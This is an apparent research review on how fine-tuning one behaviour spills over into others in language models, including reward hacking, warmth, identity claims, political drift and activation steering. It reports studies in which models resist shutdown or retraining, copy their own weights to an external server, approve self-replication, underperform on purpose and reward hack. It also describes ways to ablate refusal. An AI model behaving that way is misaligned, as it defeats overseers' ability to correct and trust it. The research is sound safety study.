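Two studies from 2025 showed that learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models on about 1,000 examples of cheating on harmless tasks, and the models became misaligned in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues found similar spillover when a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning of the kind used in production. Their study is closer to how a developer might cause the problem, because the model learned to cheat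 from its rewards rather than from deliberately bad examples.

In the production study, filtering out the episodes with reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed. Askin and colleagues cite this as a case of hidden transfer between models, and it matches the results of their own filtered distillation runs.

Golechha and colleagues reproduced the production reward-hacking study in 2026, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used the test questions from that reproduction alongside the original eight. Training on false facts led to concerning answers on both sets. Concerning answers correlated with the model's remaining belief in the true fact at 0.77 on the reproduction's questions and 0.96 on the original eight. Cheating on tests and asserting falsehoods therefore seem to spill over into some of the same behaviours.

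Reward hacking cannot yet be ranked against other donors. Domingues and colleagues include the *School of Reward Hacks* data in their collection but did not train on it for EMERGE, which required at least 4,000 examples. EMERGE also uses only supervised fine-tuning. In the trait experiments, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the same traits produced quite different spillover, so an EMERGE entry for imitated cheating might be a poor guide to spillover from cheating that a model discovers for itself.

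### The directions nobody trained

These experiments are good at identifying which harmful datasets affect other behaviours, but they provide little evidence about asymmetry. EMERGE has 13 sources and eight targets, and only sycophancy and hallucination are both. It can show that training on wrong legal advice increases discrimination, for instance, but not whether training on discriminatory answers would make legal advice worse.

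The design also makes it hard to tell whether good behaviour spreads less than bad. The controls in EMERGE were trained on good answers to the same prompts, and most of their behaviours barely changed. For anti-human sentiment and abusive content, the models started at or near zero, so they had little or no room to improve. Sycophancy and hallucination could have fallen by more than 20 points, but sycophancy didn't change and hallucination got slightly worse. However, the good answers may have been close to what the models would have written anyway, in which case the models had little to learn from them.

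Training on good answers has broad effects when a model is already misaligned. Askin and colleagues first made models misaligned with harmful data from one combination of subject and task, then trained them on good answers from the same combination or a different one. Misalignment fell close to zero in nearly every case. Distillation from aligned teachers also restored misaligned copies almost to their original state, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. The researchers suggest that earlier safety training makes realignment easier, so these experiments are not a fair test of how far good training spreads in a model that was never safe.

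None of these studies trained a model to express hostility to humans and then checked whether its code became less secure. That experiment could help distinguish between the explanations. If insecure code and hostility both depend on one toxic persona, training on either should bring out the other. If spillover depends mainly on how similar the tasks are, training on hostile conversation should have little effect on the security of a model's code.

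## Fine-tuning on harmless or desirable traits

Many developers train models to be friendly, to describe themselves in a certain way, or to refuse less often. Training on traits like these can also spill over into other behaviours. The best evidence is for warmth, which researchers tested in five models.

### Warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the published version of their warmth study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations. In the prompt, which is printed in their preprint, they told GPT-4o to use the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend and to leave every fact unchanged. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten replies.

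The warm models made more errors than the originals on medical questions (8.6 percentage points), common misconceptions (8.4), conspiracy theories (5.4) and trivia (4.9). The size of the increase depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Rise in errors after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
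| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Only about 4 of the 11 points come from sycophancy, meaning extra agreement with the user's false belief. The warm models already made about 7 points more errors when the user expressed no belief.

Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points on knowledge. Refusals of harmful requests didn't change either, possibly because of the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from six kinds of conversation, including refusals, to avoid teaching the models to stop refusing. Roughly a sixth of the conversations contained a refusal or an apology, rewritten in a warm tone.

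In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) report that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers. To test whether the training data was the cause, they wrote conversations in which disagreeable users receive warm but calming replies. The effect of warmth on refusals may depend on the conversations used to train warmth.

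The cold control models, trained on replies that kept the facts but dropped the reassurance, showed no similar rise in errors. In the published study, Ibrahim and colleagues added a cold GPT-4o, but they had to train it at a lower learning rate than the warm one because its training was unstable.

However, a cold style isn't neutral. If coldness makes a model more accurate, it could hide damage from fine-tuning, so replies rewritten in the models' usual tone would have been a better control. But hidden damage is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, also tended to raise errors, though by less and not on every task.

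Ibrahim and colleagues tested how training models to be warm or cold affects their accuracy and sycophancy, but not the reverse effect. To test that, someone could train a model to accept users' false claims in a flat tone, then score its warmth with the study's measure.

### Feelings, consciousness and AGI

In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) used GRPO on 90 questions, such as "Do you fear death?", to train five small models to express feelings of their own. The reward was the original model's rating of how humanlike each answer was. As a control, they reversed the reward, which produced models that flatly denied having feelings. They repeated both kinds of training with five random seeds.

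The differences between the two versions were small. The models trained to express feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 points lower on TruthfulQA than those trained to deny them. They also scored 0.4 to 3.6 points lower on social bias questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, but slightly higher when that information was included. These figures can't show which version's scores changed with training, because the TruthfulQA gap could also arise if training a model to deny feelings made it more truthful.

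Ishikawa and colleagues also report better resistance to sycophancy, based on a rise of 0.2 to 1.6 points in the share of correct answers on a sycophancy test. This share is an average over four versions of each question, including one in which the user gives no opinion and one in which the user is right. The models trained to express feelings also gave more explicit answers, which would raise the score even if they were no better at resisting wrong opinions.

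Training models to claim consciousness seems to have larger effects. In *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues trained models to say they are conscious. According to a summary by Ishikawa and colleagues, the models then expressed sadness about shutdown, an aversion to having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy. None of these preferences appeared in the training text, and the models stayed cooperative on practical tasks. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

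In *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2026) trained the same three models to claim to be artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each training set had 600 questions and answers about identity and 600 ordinary instructions. The control used the same design, but its identity answers denied being AGI. They then used another model to try to provoke bad behaviour from each fine-tuned model in ten scenarios with working tools.

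The version of GPT-4.1 that claimed to be AGI clearly differed from the control, with an average score for concerning behaviour of 5.35 against 3.90. In one scenario where the model learns it will soon be retrained, this version copied its own weights to an external server in both runs, which neither the control nor the original model did. Resistance to shutdown showed no clear change when the scenario didn't also threaten retraining or a new goal. In the two open models, the score gaps were +0.25 and −0.10, both within the error bars.

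This evidence is thin, with one training run per condition and 20 conversations per model. The control, GPT-4.1 trained to deny being AGI, also blackmailed much less often than the original model in a separate test, so part of any gap may come from the denial. A reader of the study objected that a model that claims to be AGI may mainly be learning to boast or lie. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggested a version that makes the claim humbly, which would help separate the two.

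The contrast between GPT-4.1 and the open models is hard to interpret. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service and the open models with LoRA adapters, which may produce weaker effects. The open control models also behaved badly fairly often, which left less room for the other open models to differ from them.

### What "I" refers to

Training a model on claims about itself can also have specific effects. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) taught five open models one of five answers to the question of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The training data for each answer consisted of 1,200 short dialogues stating what the model is and when it would cease to exist. They used another model to check that no dialogue contained a wish, a value judgement or a claim to consciousness.

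Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposes to end one of these five things and leave the other four alone. They also asked the models whether to approve an extra copy of themselves or of an unrelated system that would bring no practical benefit.

| What "I" refers to | Change in rejecting its end (points) | Approves copying itself | Approves copying an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|
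| Original models | – | 15% | 0% |
| Weights | +45 | 53% | 29% |
| Running process | +52 | 24% | 13% |
| Model family | +27 | 42% | 19% |
| Goal | +8 | 43% | 16% |
| Preferences | +24 | 45% | 25% |

Every version became more likely to protect what it had learned to call "I", but 14 of the 20 effects on protecting other things were negative. For example, models that identified with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject changes to anything else. Averaging the signed effects would suggest that this training reduced self-protection, while averaging their absolute values would make it look like a strong donor.

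Hao and Ho consider the increase in self-replication their most important result for alignment, but most of the increase isn't specific to the self. Models that identified with their weights approved copying themselves 38 points more often than the original models, and they also approved copying an unrelated system 29 points more often. Any fine-tuning could produce this pattern by raising approval generally, and the study didn't include neutral training to test for that. Comparing the five versions with each other controls for some of any such general increase, which makes the selective protection the more convincing result.

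The models could also influence their successors in these scenarios, and the original models configured a successor to follow its operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41% to 46% of the time, and otherwise mostly made the successor a continuation of themselves. All of these results come from choices between listed options in imagined situations, so they are weaker evidence than the AGI experiment, in which the models could act.

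### Helpfulness without refusals

Developers sometimes want a model that complies with every request, however harmful, for example to test whether it could help with a cyberattack. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The training data also included mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

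The models complied, but they also gave some misaligned answers to harmless questions, endorsed users' delusions and often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given. They kept complying even when the system prompt told them to refuse. When the researchers ran the SFT stage with the same amount of harmless data instead, compliance with harmful requests stayed low and no severe misalignment appeared, so the compliance data seems to be responsible. A welcome side effect was that the Qwen models became less likely to refuse questions about topics that are politically sensitive in China, even in Chinese, although all the training was in English.

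Betley and colleagues had found that a model could learn to comply with harmful requests without becoming broadly misaligned. The data may explain the difference, since the amount of misalignment in the helpful-only experiments depended on the source of the compliance data.

The researchers reduced most of the side effects by giving the models a fuller character. They wrote a description of a well-behaved helpful-only assistant and trained the models on questions and answers about it. They also trained one version on synthetic documents based on the description. Both versions were less misaligned, expressed less regret and obeyed more often when the system prompt told them to refuse. Both still endorsed delusions, despite training meant to prevent this. The version trained on documents also became more likely to do badly on arithmetic on purpose when a good score would have interfered with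 its assigned goal.

Helpful-only training also made the models less warm. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a break-up and then asked about something else, the original models almost always expressed sympathy, while many helpful-only models just answered the question. Brazilek and Seawell (2026) similarly report in *Helpfulness Hurts* that training for helpfulness weakened the compassion instilled by earlier training.

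Warmth training makes models more sycophantic, but sycophancy doesn't always come with warmth. Models trained for compliance were sycophantic and showed less warmth than before. This is only indirect evidence about whether sycophancy training would increase warmth, because the researchers didn't train for sycophancy itself.

### Political views from economics answers

Fine-tuning can also give a model a trait that its developer never intended. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced sets of answers to 200 economics questions, all dry, factually defensible and acceptable to content moderation. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and had a judge model score each resulting model's political lean on other topics.

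Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most topics, and fine-tuning on left-leaning answers moved it to the left. These topics included criminal justice, the environment and everyday choices such as holidays. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, and accuracy on school mathematics stayed within a point of the original model's. Fine-tuning on balanced answers also moved the model to the right, so comparisons with the original model overstate the effect of the right-leaning slant and understate that of the left-leaning one.

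Data that a business might use had similar effects. Training on 62 slanted answers about business and finance shifted the model about three quarters as far as the economics data did. Training on 50 answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a diversity and inclusion consultant, moved the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

Graham and colleagues also scored how extreme the models' answers were, from 0 to 1, on prompts designed to draw out hard-right or hard-left views:

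| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Food pseudoscience | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers a political identity from the training data and applies it elsewhere. But an acquired right-wing identity doesn't explain why training on right-leaning economics made the model more extreme on hard-left prompts by 0.20, about as much as on hard-right ones. The training may also have made the model more likely to argue for whatever a prompt suggests, although it gave extreme answers to some open questions too. When asked neutrally what it thought of a social group, it gave an extreme answer 28% of the time, while the original model never did.

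Some of the shift may come from word association. Models trained on right-leaning data also preferred turning right at a fork in the road and stirring clockwise, though their preference between east and west did not change.

The political effects also appeared in a multiple-choice test that needed no judge, and in Gemma-3 12B, where the shift was about half as large for left-leaning data and a fifth as large for right-leaning data. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data halved the leftward shift, which remained significant in all ten political categories, while the rightward shift remained significant in only two.

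Taste in music affected political views as well. Training on 100 answers from the point of view of a conservative country-music fan raised the hard-right score to 0.65. Economics training also changed cultural taste, so politics and taste seem to influence each other. Graham and colleagues also cite *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), in which an outdated classification of birds was enough to shift a model's apparent identity.

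### The same content in a different tone

Graham and colleagues varied the style of some datasets while keeping the content the same, which is the best test here of whether style spreads. Rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's usual tone weakened their political effect. They also wrote accurate answers about food safety in two styles, one plain and one like a wellness magazine. After training on the wellness style, the model pushed back less against dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 instead of 0.74.

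Across 12 subjects, from medicine to gardening, fine-tuning on the plain answers lowered the judge's score for credulous or wellness-style answers by 0.04 to 0.21, while fine-tuning on the wellness style raised it by 0.21 to 0.55. The scores started between 0.06 and 0.28, so they had much less room to fall than to rise. As a share of the available room, the plain answers moved them by half to three quarters, and the wellness style by a fifth to nearly three quarters. By this measure, good training spread at least as widely as bad training in this experiment.

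However, scores on the neutral questions moved by 0.27 in both directions, unlike in the economics experiment. Questions about topics such as jigsaw puzzles leave little room for pseudoscientific beliefs, so the judge was probably scoring tone as well as belief. The drop in pushback is better evidence that a style can change behaviour that matters.

### How often a behaviour stays narrow

All these experiments tested traits that someone already suspected might spread. *Spillover Model Organisms*, a public collection of 2,783 LoRA adapters for Qwen3-14B, covers a much wider range of behaviours. Each adapter was trained on 48 synthetic documents to learn one deliberate oddity in a narrow domain, such as classifying the octopus as a mammal.

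Reach, the collection's measure of spread, is the average probability an adapter assigns to the answer that fits its trained behaviour, across forced-choice questions on many related and distant topics. In some adapters, the behaviour almost disappears on distant topics, while in others it is about as common there as on topics close to the trained one.

Reach is an average, so a value of 0.3 could mean a probability of 0.3 on every topic, or 0.9 on a third of the topics and zero on the rest. The index therefore also lists the share of topics on which the behaviour appears. Reach also doesn't subtract the original model's probability. If the original model already gives the answer a quarter of the time, a reach of 0.3 means training changed little. The accompanying dataset includes the difference between the trained and original models' probabilities, which is a closer measure of spillover.

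The collection can't show how often ordinary fine-tuning stays narrow, because its creators planned how far each behaviour should spread. The intended reach is listed as "medium" on the *Spillover model organism* card for an adapter that judges jumpsuits dangerous, and as "leaky" on the equivalent card for garlic presses. The distribution of reach will partly reflect how many behaviours of each kind the creators chose to include.

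Reach measures spread across topics, while a transfer map measures spread across behaviours. If an adapter trained to call garlic presses dangerous also calls kitchen knives dangerous, the same behaviour has spread to a new topic. If the adapter becomes more sycophantic, a different behaviour has changed. A behaviour could have very high reach and no spillover.

### Identity and style compared with facts

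These results may mean that identity and style spread further than factual content. This is plausible, because a model's tone and character affect nearly every answer, while a fact about octopuses affects few. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that training on character dispositions caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than training on incorrect advice. OpenAI found that training models to answer incorrectly in a narrow domain caused emergent misalignment, while training them to answer correctly did not.

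The comparison isn't fair yet, because a model may learn little from training on correct answers, whether or not facts spread. The effects of identity training don't always spread widely either. It had no clear effect on the open models trained to claim to be AGI, and in Hao and Ho's experiment it mostly redirected self-protection.

Publication bias probably exaggerates the difference. Researchers usually don't publish a paper when a model learns to write shorter paragraphs and otherwise stays the same, but they do when a model learns about music and starts expressing hard-right views. They also choose which traits to train and which tests to run, and can keep looking until they find an effect. The AGI study did report weak results for two of its three models, but it also had a striking result for the third.

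The 24-trait experiment by Hunter and colleagues is less open to this bias because it measured every trait against every other. Claims of sentience also stood out in that experiment, so the strong effects of some identity claims are unlikely to come from selection alone. But the experiment included no purely factual beliefs to compare them with.

Some identity claims and styles therefore spread strongly to other behaviours, but it isn't clear that identity and style in general spread more than facts. A fair test would draw traits at random from each group, train them equally strongly and run the same tests on all. The adapter collection could supply the factual traits without further training. Researchers would only need to test a random sample of the adapters for sycophancy, refusal and honesty, and publish the results even if they found no change.

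## What weights and activations show about direction

Building a transfer map by training takes at least one run for every source, so researchers want to predict spillover from the model's internals instead. They look at the weights, which training changes, and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. In both cases, they usually represent a behaviour as a vector, a list of numbers with a direction and a length.

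### Adding and subtracting behaviours

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it:

τ_A = θ_A − θ_0

Adding τ_A to the original weights recovers the fine-tuned model. Adding a multiple, λτ_A, strengthens or weakens the effect of fine-tuning, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the task.

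"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested subtraction by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model cut its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments cut them only to 1.8%, and a random change of the same size had no effect.

Adding task vectors to a single model lets it perform several tasks. Across eight image classification tasks, models with two task vectors added kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight added kept 91.2%.

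Vectors can also form analogies. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled examples, Ilharco and colleagues took a sentiment vector from Amazon reviews, added a vector for predicting Yelp text and subtracted one for predicting Amazon text. This raised the accuracy of a small model from 88.6% to 89.9%, about halfway to the 91.1% it reached with labelled Yelp reviews.

Addition works well only if the vectors are close to orthogonal (at right angles), according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). Most of the image task vectors were, except those for similar tasks such as reading digits. Vectors for personality traits overlap more. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports cosine similarities above 0.3 between its ten trait vectors, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means orthogonal and −1 means opposite directions. Merging the vectors for five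 traits weakened their effects. The paper attributes the overlap to the fact that all ten vectors came from training to hold a conversation in character.

Overlap of that kind is drift, and Hunter and colleagues found a lot of it in an earlier version of their experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base towards 24 traits and recorded how each run shifted the activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between these shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits with opposite effects on behaviour. A single shared direction made up about half the length of each shift. After they removed it, the shifts for opposite traits still opposed each other no more than those for random pairs did.

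Contrastive weight steering is one way to remove drift from a weight vector. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracts the second set of weights from the first, which cancels any change that both copies share. The developer then adds a multiple of the difference to the original model.

*C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applied this to refusals, using the same harmful prompts for both copies. For requests about crime, the method increased Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 42.2% to 86.0%, but also increased its refusals of harmless requests from 1.2% to 15.4%. When the edit was restricted to the weights that contributed most to refusals, the model refused 83.6% of harmful requests and only 2.6% of harmless ones. In the three Gemma models,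 the restriction made almost no difference to refusals of harmless requests.

Another remedy for interference is to force the weight updates for different tasks to be orthogonal, as *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proposes. But orthogonality is symmetric, so this can't be used to reduce spillover in one direction only.

### Why a cosine has no direction

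The cosine between two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |u| is the length of u. Swapping u and v leaves it unchanged. It therefore makes the same prediction for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A, like the similarity scores that researchers use to choose training tasks.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built a vector for each of 67 behaviours by comparing a model's activations on prompts that express the behaviour with those on prompts that suppress it. They then added one vector at a time to the activations of three models, and a judge model scored the answers for all 67 behaviours. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, so the researchers used only these as sources of spillover.

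Between a third and a half of the side effects were statistically significant. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects, and the best alternative similarity measure explained 23%. A vector's low cosine similarity to the refusal vector was no evidence that steering with it would leave refusals unchanged.

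One shared pattern, which makes answers either more elaborate or more terse, accounts for about 64% of the variance in these effects. But roughly half of the significant effects hardly changed when Ong and colleagues removed that pattern. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) also found a shared effect among five vectors for an AI agent's traits, all of which mainly made the agent act more autonomously. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration each moved autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but their own traits by only 0.52 and 0.40.

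To predict direction, Ong and colleagues used a steering vector to represent the source behaviour and a probe, a simple classifier that detects a behaviour from activations, to represent the target. They estimated how a change at one layer affects a later one, passed the steering vector through that estimate and applied the probe to the result. The method predicted the right sign for 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as large. The size of an effect depended mainly on the target, as it had in the task and trait experiments.

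### One small training step

The same distinction between source and target appears in the mathematics of fine-tuning. Let L_A be the loss that a developer minimises to train behaviour A, and f_B the score on a test of behaviour B. The gradient of a function, written ∇, lists how fast the function changes as each weight increases. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η∇L_A, where η is the step size. If the step is small, B's score changes by approximately

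Δf_B ≈ −η ∇f_B · ∇L_A

Suppose the developer trains directly on the scores, so that L_A = −f_A and L_B = −f_B. Training A changes B by η ∇f_B · ∇f_A, and training B changes A by η ∇f_A · ∇f_B. The two changes are equal, so spillover is symmetric.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a different loss, which falls as the example answers become more probable. Let g_A and g_B be the directions in which training on the examples for A and B moves the weights. The two effects are now η ∇f_B · g_A and η ∇f_A · g_B. They involve four different vectors, so they need not be equal.

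A model with two weights can show this. Let ∇f_A = (1, 0), ∇f_B = (0.5, 1) and η = 0.1. Suppose the examples for A push the weights in the direction (1, 0.3) and the examples for B push them in the direction (−0.2, 1.1). These directions differ from the gradients because both sets of examples also teach something besides the intended behaviour, such as a writing style.

| Training | A on A | A on B | B on A | B on B |
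|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the score itself | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.125 |
| On example answers | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| On the score itself, first step of Adam | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.15 |

Training on example answers works equally well for both behaviours, but training A raises B, while training B lowers A. The cosine between the changes produced by the two kinds of training is +0.11 in both directions, so it would not reveal this asymmetry.

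The last row uses Adam, a common optimiser. Its first step depends only on the sign of each entry in the gradient, so it moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. For B, the push becomes (1, 1) instead of (0.5, 1), which doubles its effect on A. The symmetry is therefore exact only for plain gradient descent.

### A possible reason for the symmetry of GRPO

In Hunter and colleagues' trait experiments, the effect of B on A predicted the effect of A on B much better under GRPO than under supervised fine-tuning. The formula suggests one possible reason, which they did not test.

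Their GRPO reward came from the same judge that scored the tests. Reinforcement learning estimates the gradient of the expected reward from the model's own answers:

∇E[r] = E[ r ∇log π(y) ]

Here r is the reward for an answer y, π(y) is the answer's probability under the model, and E is the average over answers the model produces. Training on this gradient is close to training on the test score, where spillover is symmetric. Supervised fine-tuning instead trained the model to imitate answers written mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.6, including their phrasing, length and manner, so its updates can differ a lot from the gradient of the score.

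GRPO matches the ideal case only loosely, because it rescales rewards within each group of answers and the test questions differ from the training questions. The runs also took up to 15 steps, which may be too many for the small-step formula to hold.

A developer could test this explanation by having a judge mark whether each of the model's own answers shows the trait, then running supervised fine-tuning only on the answers that do. The first training step would move the weights in the same direction as the gradient of the expected reward. If the explanation is right, spillover should be about as symmetric as under GRPO. Spillover as lopsided as after imitating Claude would mean that something else causes the asymmetry.

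### Step size, curvature and saturation

Even training directly on the score can give asymmetric results if the steps differ in size. In the two-weight example, tripling the step for B raises its effect on A from 0.05 to 0.15, while the effect of A on B stays at 0.05.

Dividing by the on-target effect corrects for this but creates another asymmetry. The first row of the table gives 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 for A and 0.05/0.125 = 0.4 for B. In general, the ratio for A is (∇f_A · ∇f_B)/|∇f_A|², so a behaviour whose score responds weakly to the weights appears to cause more spillover, because reaching the same gain takes a larger weight change, which also shifts other behaviours more. The ratio is still more useful to a developer who wants a fixed amount of improvement, but it can differ between directions even when each step has a symmetric effect.

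Longer training also brings in curvature, because gradients change as the weights move. If training A changes the weights by Δ_A in total, a better approximation is

Δf_B ≈ ∇f_B · Δ_A + ½ Δ_Aᵀ H_B Δ_A

where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B's score. The reverse effect depends on H_A and Δ_B instead, so the second terms will usually differ.

The results of Ilharco and colleagues suggest that the effect of a task vector on other abilities is not linear. In their largest image model, fine-tuning on one of the eight tasks lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, from 75.5% to 72.6% on average. Subtracting the task vectors also lowered it, to 72.9%, whereas a linear effect would have raised it. The added and subtracted vectors may have had different lengths, but if the effect were linear, that would change only the size of the gain.

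*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) also tested the linear picture, by replacing fine-tuned image models with linear approximations. Adding task vectors gave clearly lower accuracy in these than in the real models, so the real models rely partly on non-linear effects when they combine tasks.

Saturation is a kind of curvature that comes from the ends of the scale. Suppose training A raises the log-odds of B by 1, and training B raises the log-odds of A by 1. If A starts at 50% and B at 95%, A rises by 23 percentage points and B by only 3. For one small step on the scores themselves, the spillover would still be equal in both directions, because a score near its ceiling has a small gradient, so training on it affects the other score as little as training on the other affects it. The asymmetry appears when the developer trains longer on the saturated behaviour to get a visible gain.

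### Measuring the first step in a real model

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested the small-step formula on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The target score was the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, measured on 75 groups of prompts unrelated to the training data. Nadaf calculated how much the first Adam step on a dataset would raise this score for each group, then fine-tuned the model and measured the actual change.

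The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80. The relationship was almost the same after 375 steps as after 20, so the first-order approximation holds well beyond one step, at least for log-probabilities.

However, the predictions mostly captured which prompts are easy to move, whatever the training data. Across prompts, the readings for insecure code and for the same code written for teaching correlated at 0.99. Insecure code pushed harder towards misaligned answers, but only by about 7% of the push they shared. Ordinary chat data pointed towards misalignment slightly more than insecure code, with a cosine of 0.023 against 0.019. A random direction had a cosine of about 0.000003, so almost any real text seems to push this score up.

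The written answers did not follow the predictions. After training, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers from the insecure-code models were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% from the teaching-code models. First-order measurements may therefore work well for finding targets that move easily, but they do not yet rank sources reliably.

### When some spillover is unavoidable

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that under certain conditions fine-tuning must change a model's outputs elsewhere. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the outputs on a separate set of inputs. The theorem says that

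spillover ≥ c · ( γ‖r₀‖ / (ασ) )²

where c is a constant and ‖r₀‖ is the size of the initial error on the fine-tuning examples. α is a scaling factor for the outputs, and σ is the most that the outputs on those examples can change per unit of movement in the weights. The important quantity is γ, the tangent-space overlap. Fine-tuning on a few examples moves the weights mainly within a small set of directions, and γ is the smallest effect on the separate inputs per unit of movement in any of them.

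In a linear model, removing an error of size ‖r₀‖ requires moving the weights by at least ‖r₀‖/(ασ). Each unit of that movement changes the other outputs by a root mean square of at least γ, so multiplying the two and squaring gives the bound. The proof for non-linear models shows that curvature is too small to cancel this effect.

The theorem assumes that training uses squared error and plain gradient descent on far fewer examples than there are weights, and that it reduces the error on those examples to zero. It also assumes that the model is smooth enough, and the initial error small enough, that the weights barely move and the model behaves almost linearly. The bound weakens as the number of examples grows, because γ depends on the direction with the least effect. Language model training usually uses other losses and optimisers, and Awasthi and colleagues ran their experiments only on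 small models with synthetic data.

Keeping the weights close to their starting point is not enough to prevent spillover. In a small network with one attention layer, a penalty on weight changes greatly reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the overlap was high.

The theorem can't predict which behaviour will change or in which direction. It adds up squared changes over all the separate inputs, so an improvement counts the same as a harm. The outputs can also change without affecting a given behaviour, for example if the model only chooses different words. The theorem also doesn't show which of two behaviours affects the other more. Swapping source and target gives a second lower bound, but the effect with the higher bound isn't necessarily the larger one.

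### Removing refusal categories from activations

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, searched activations for the source of asymmetry. They studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five categories of requests that a model might refuse: harmful, copyright-related, sexual (NSFW), deceptive or malicious, and against platform policy.

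For each category, they told a model either to comply or to follow safety policies strictly, and compared the activations at the last token of the prompt. They summarised the differences with two directions, which span a plane called the category's subspace. Then they removed the part of the activations that lay in this plane and measured how the model's preference for the word "REFUSE" over "COMPLY" changed for each category. This intervention deletes information while the model runs, without fine-tuning it or otherwise changing its weights.

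One proposed geometric explanation for the effects is how much two categories' subspaces overlap, which is the same whichever category is the source. Another is the angle between the source's subspace and the directions most closely tied to the decision to refuse or comply. Each category has its own angle, so this could explain why two categories affect each other differently. Under this explanation, a smaller angle should mean larger effects on other categories.

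The table gives results for two of the models. The effects are changes in log-odds, and negative numbers mean less refusal.

| Category removed | Gemma-2-9B: angle | Effect on itself | Mean effect on the others | Mistral-7B: angle | Effect on itself | Mean effect on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | 49° | −8.17 | −7.76 | 65° | −16.20 | −15.24 |
| Deceptive or malicious | 75° | −7.86 | −7.41 | 35° | −0.57 | −0.48 |
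| Copyright | 37° | +3.84 | +3.15 | 72° | −1.48 | −1.54 |
| NSFW | 80° | +0.98 | +0.84 | 56° | −17.27 | −16.81 |
| Harmful | 57° | −0.47 | −0.27 | 73° | −0.15 | −0.22 |

In Gemma-2-9B, removing the against-policy subspace lowered refusal of harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the harmful subspace lowered refusal of against-policy requests by only 0.21. Sharma and colleagues describe categories with broad effects, such as against-policy, as upstream control points.

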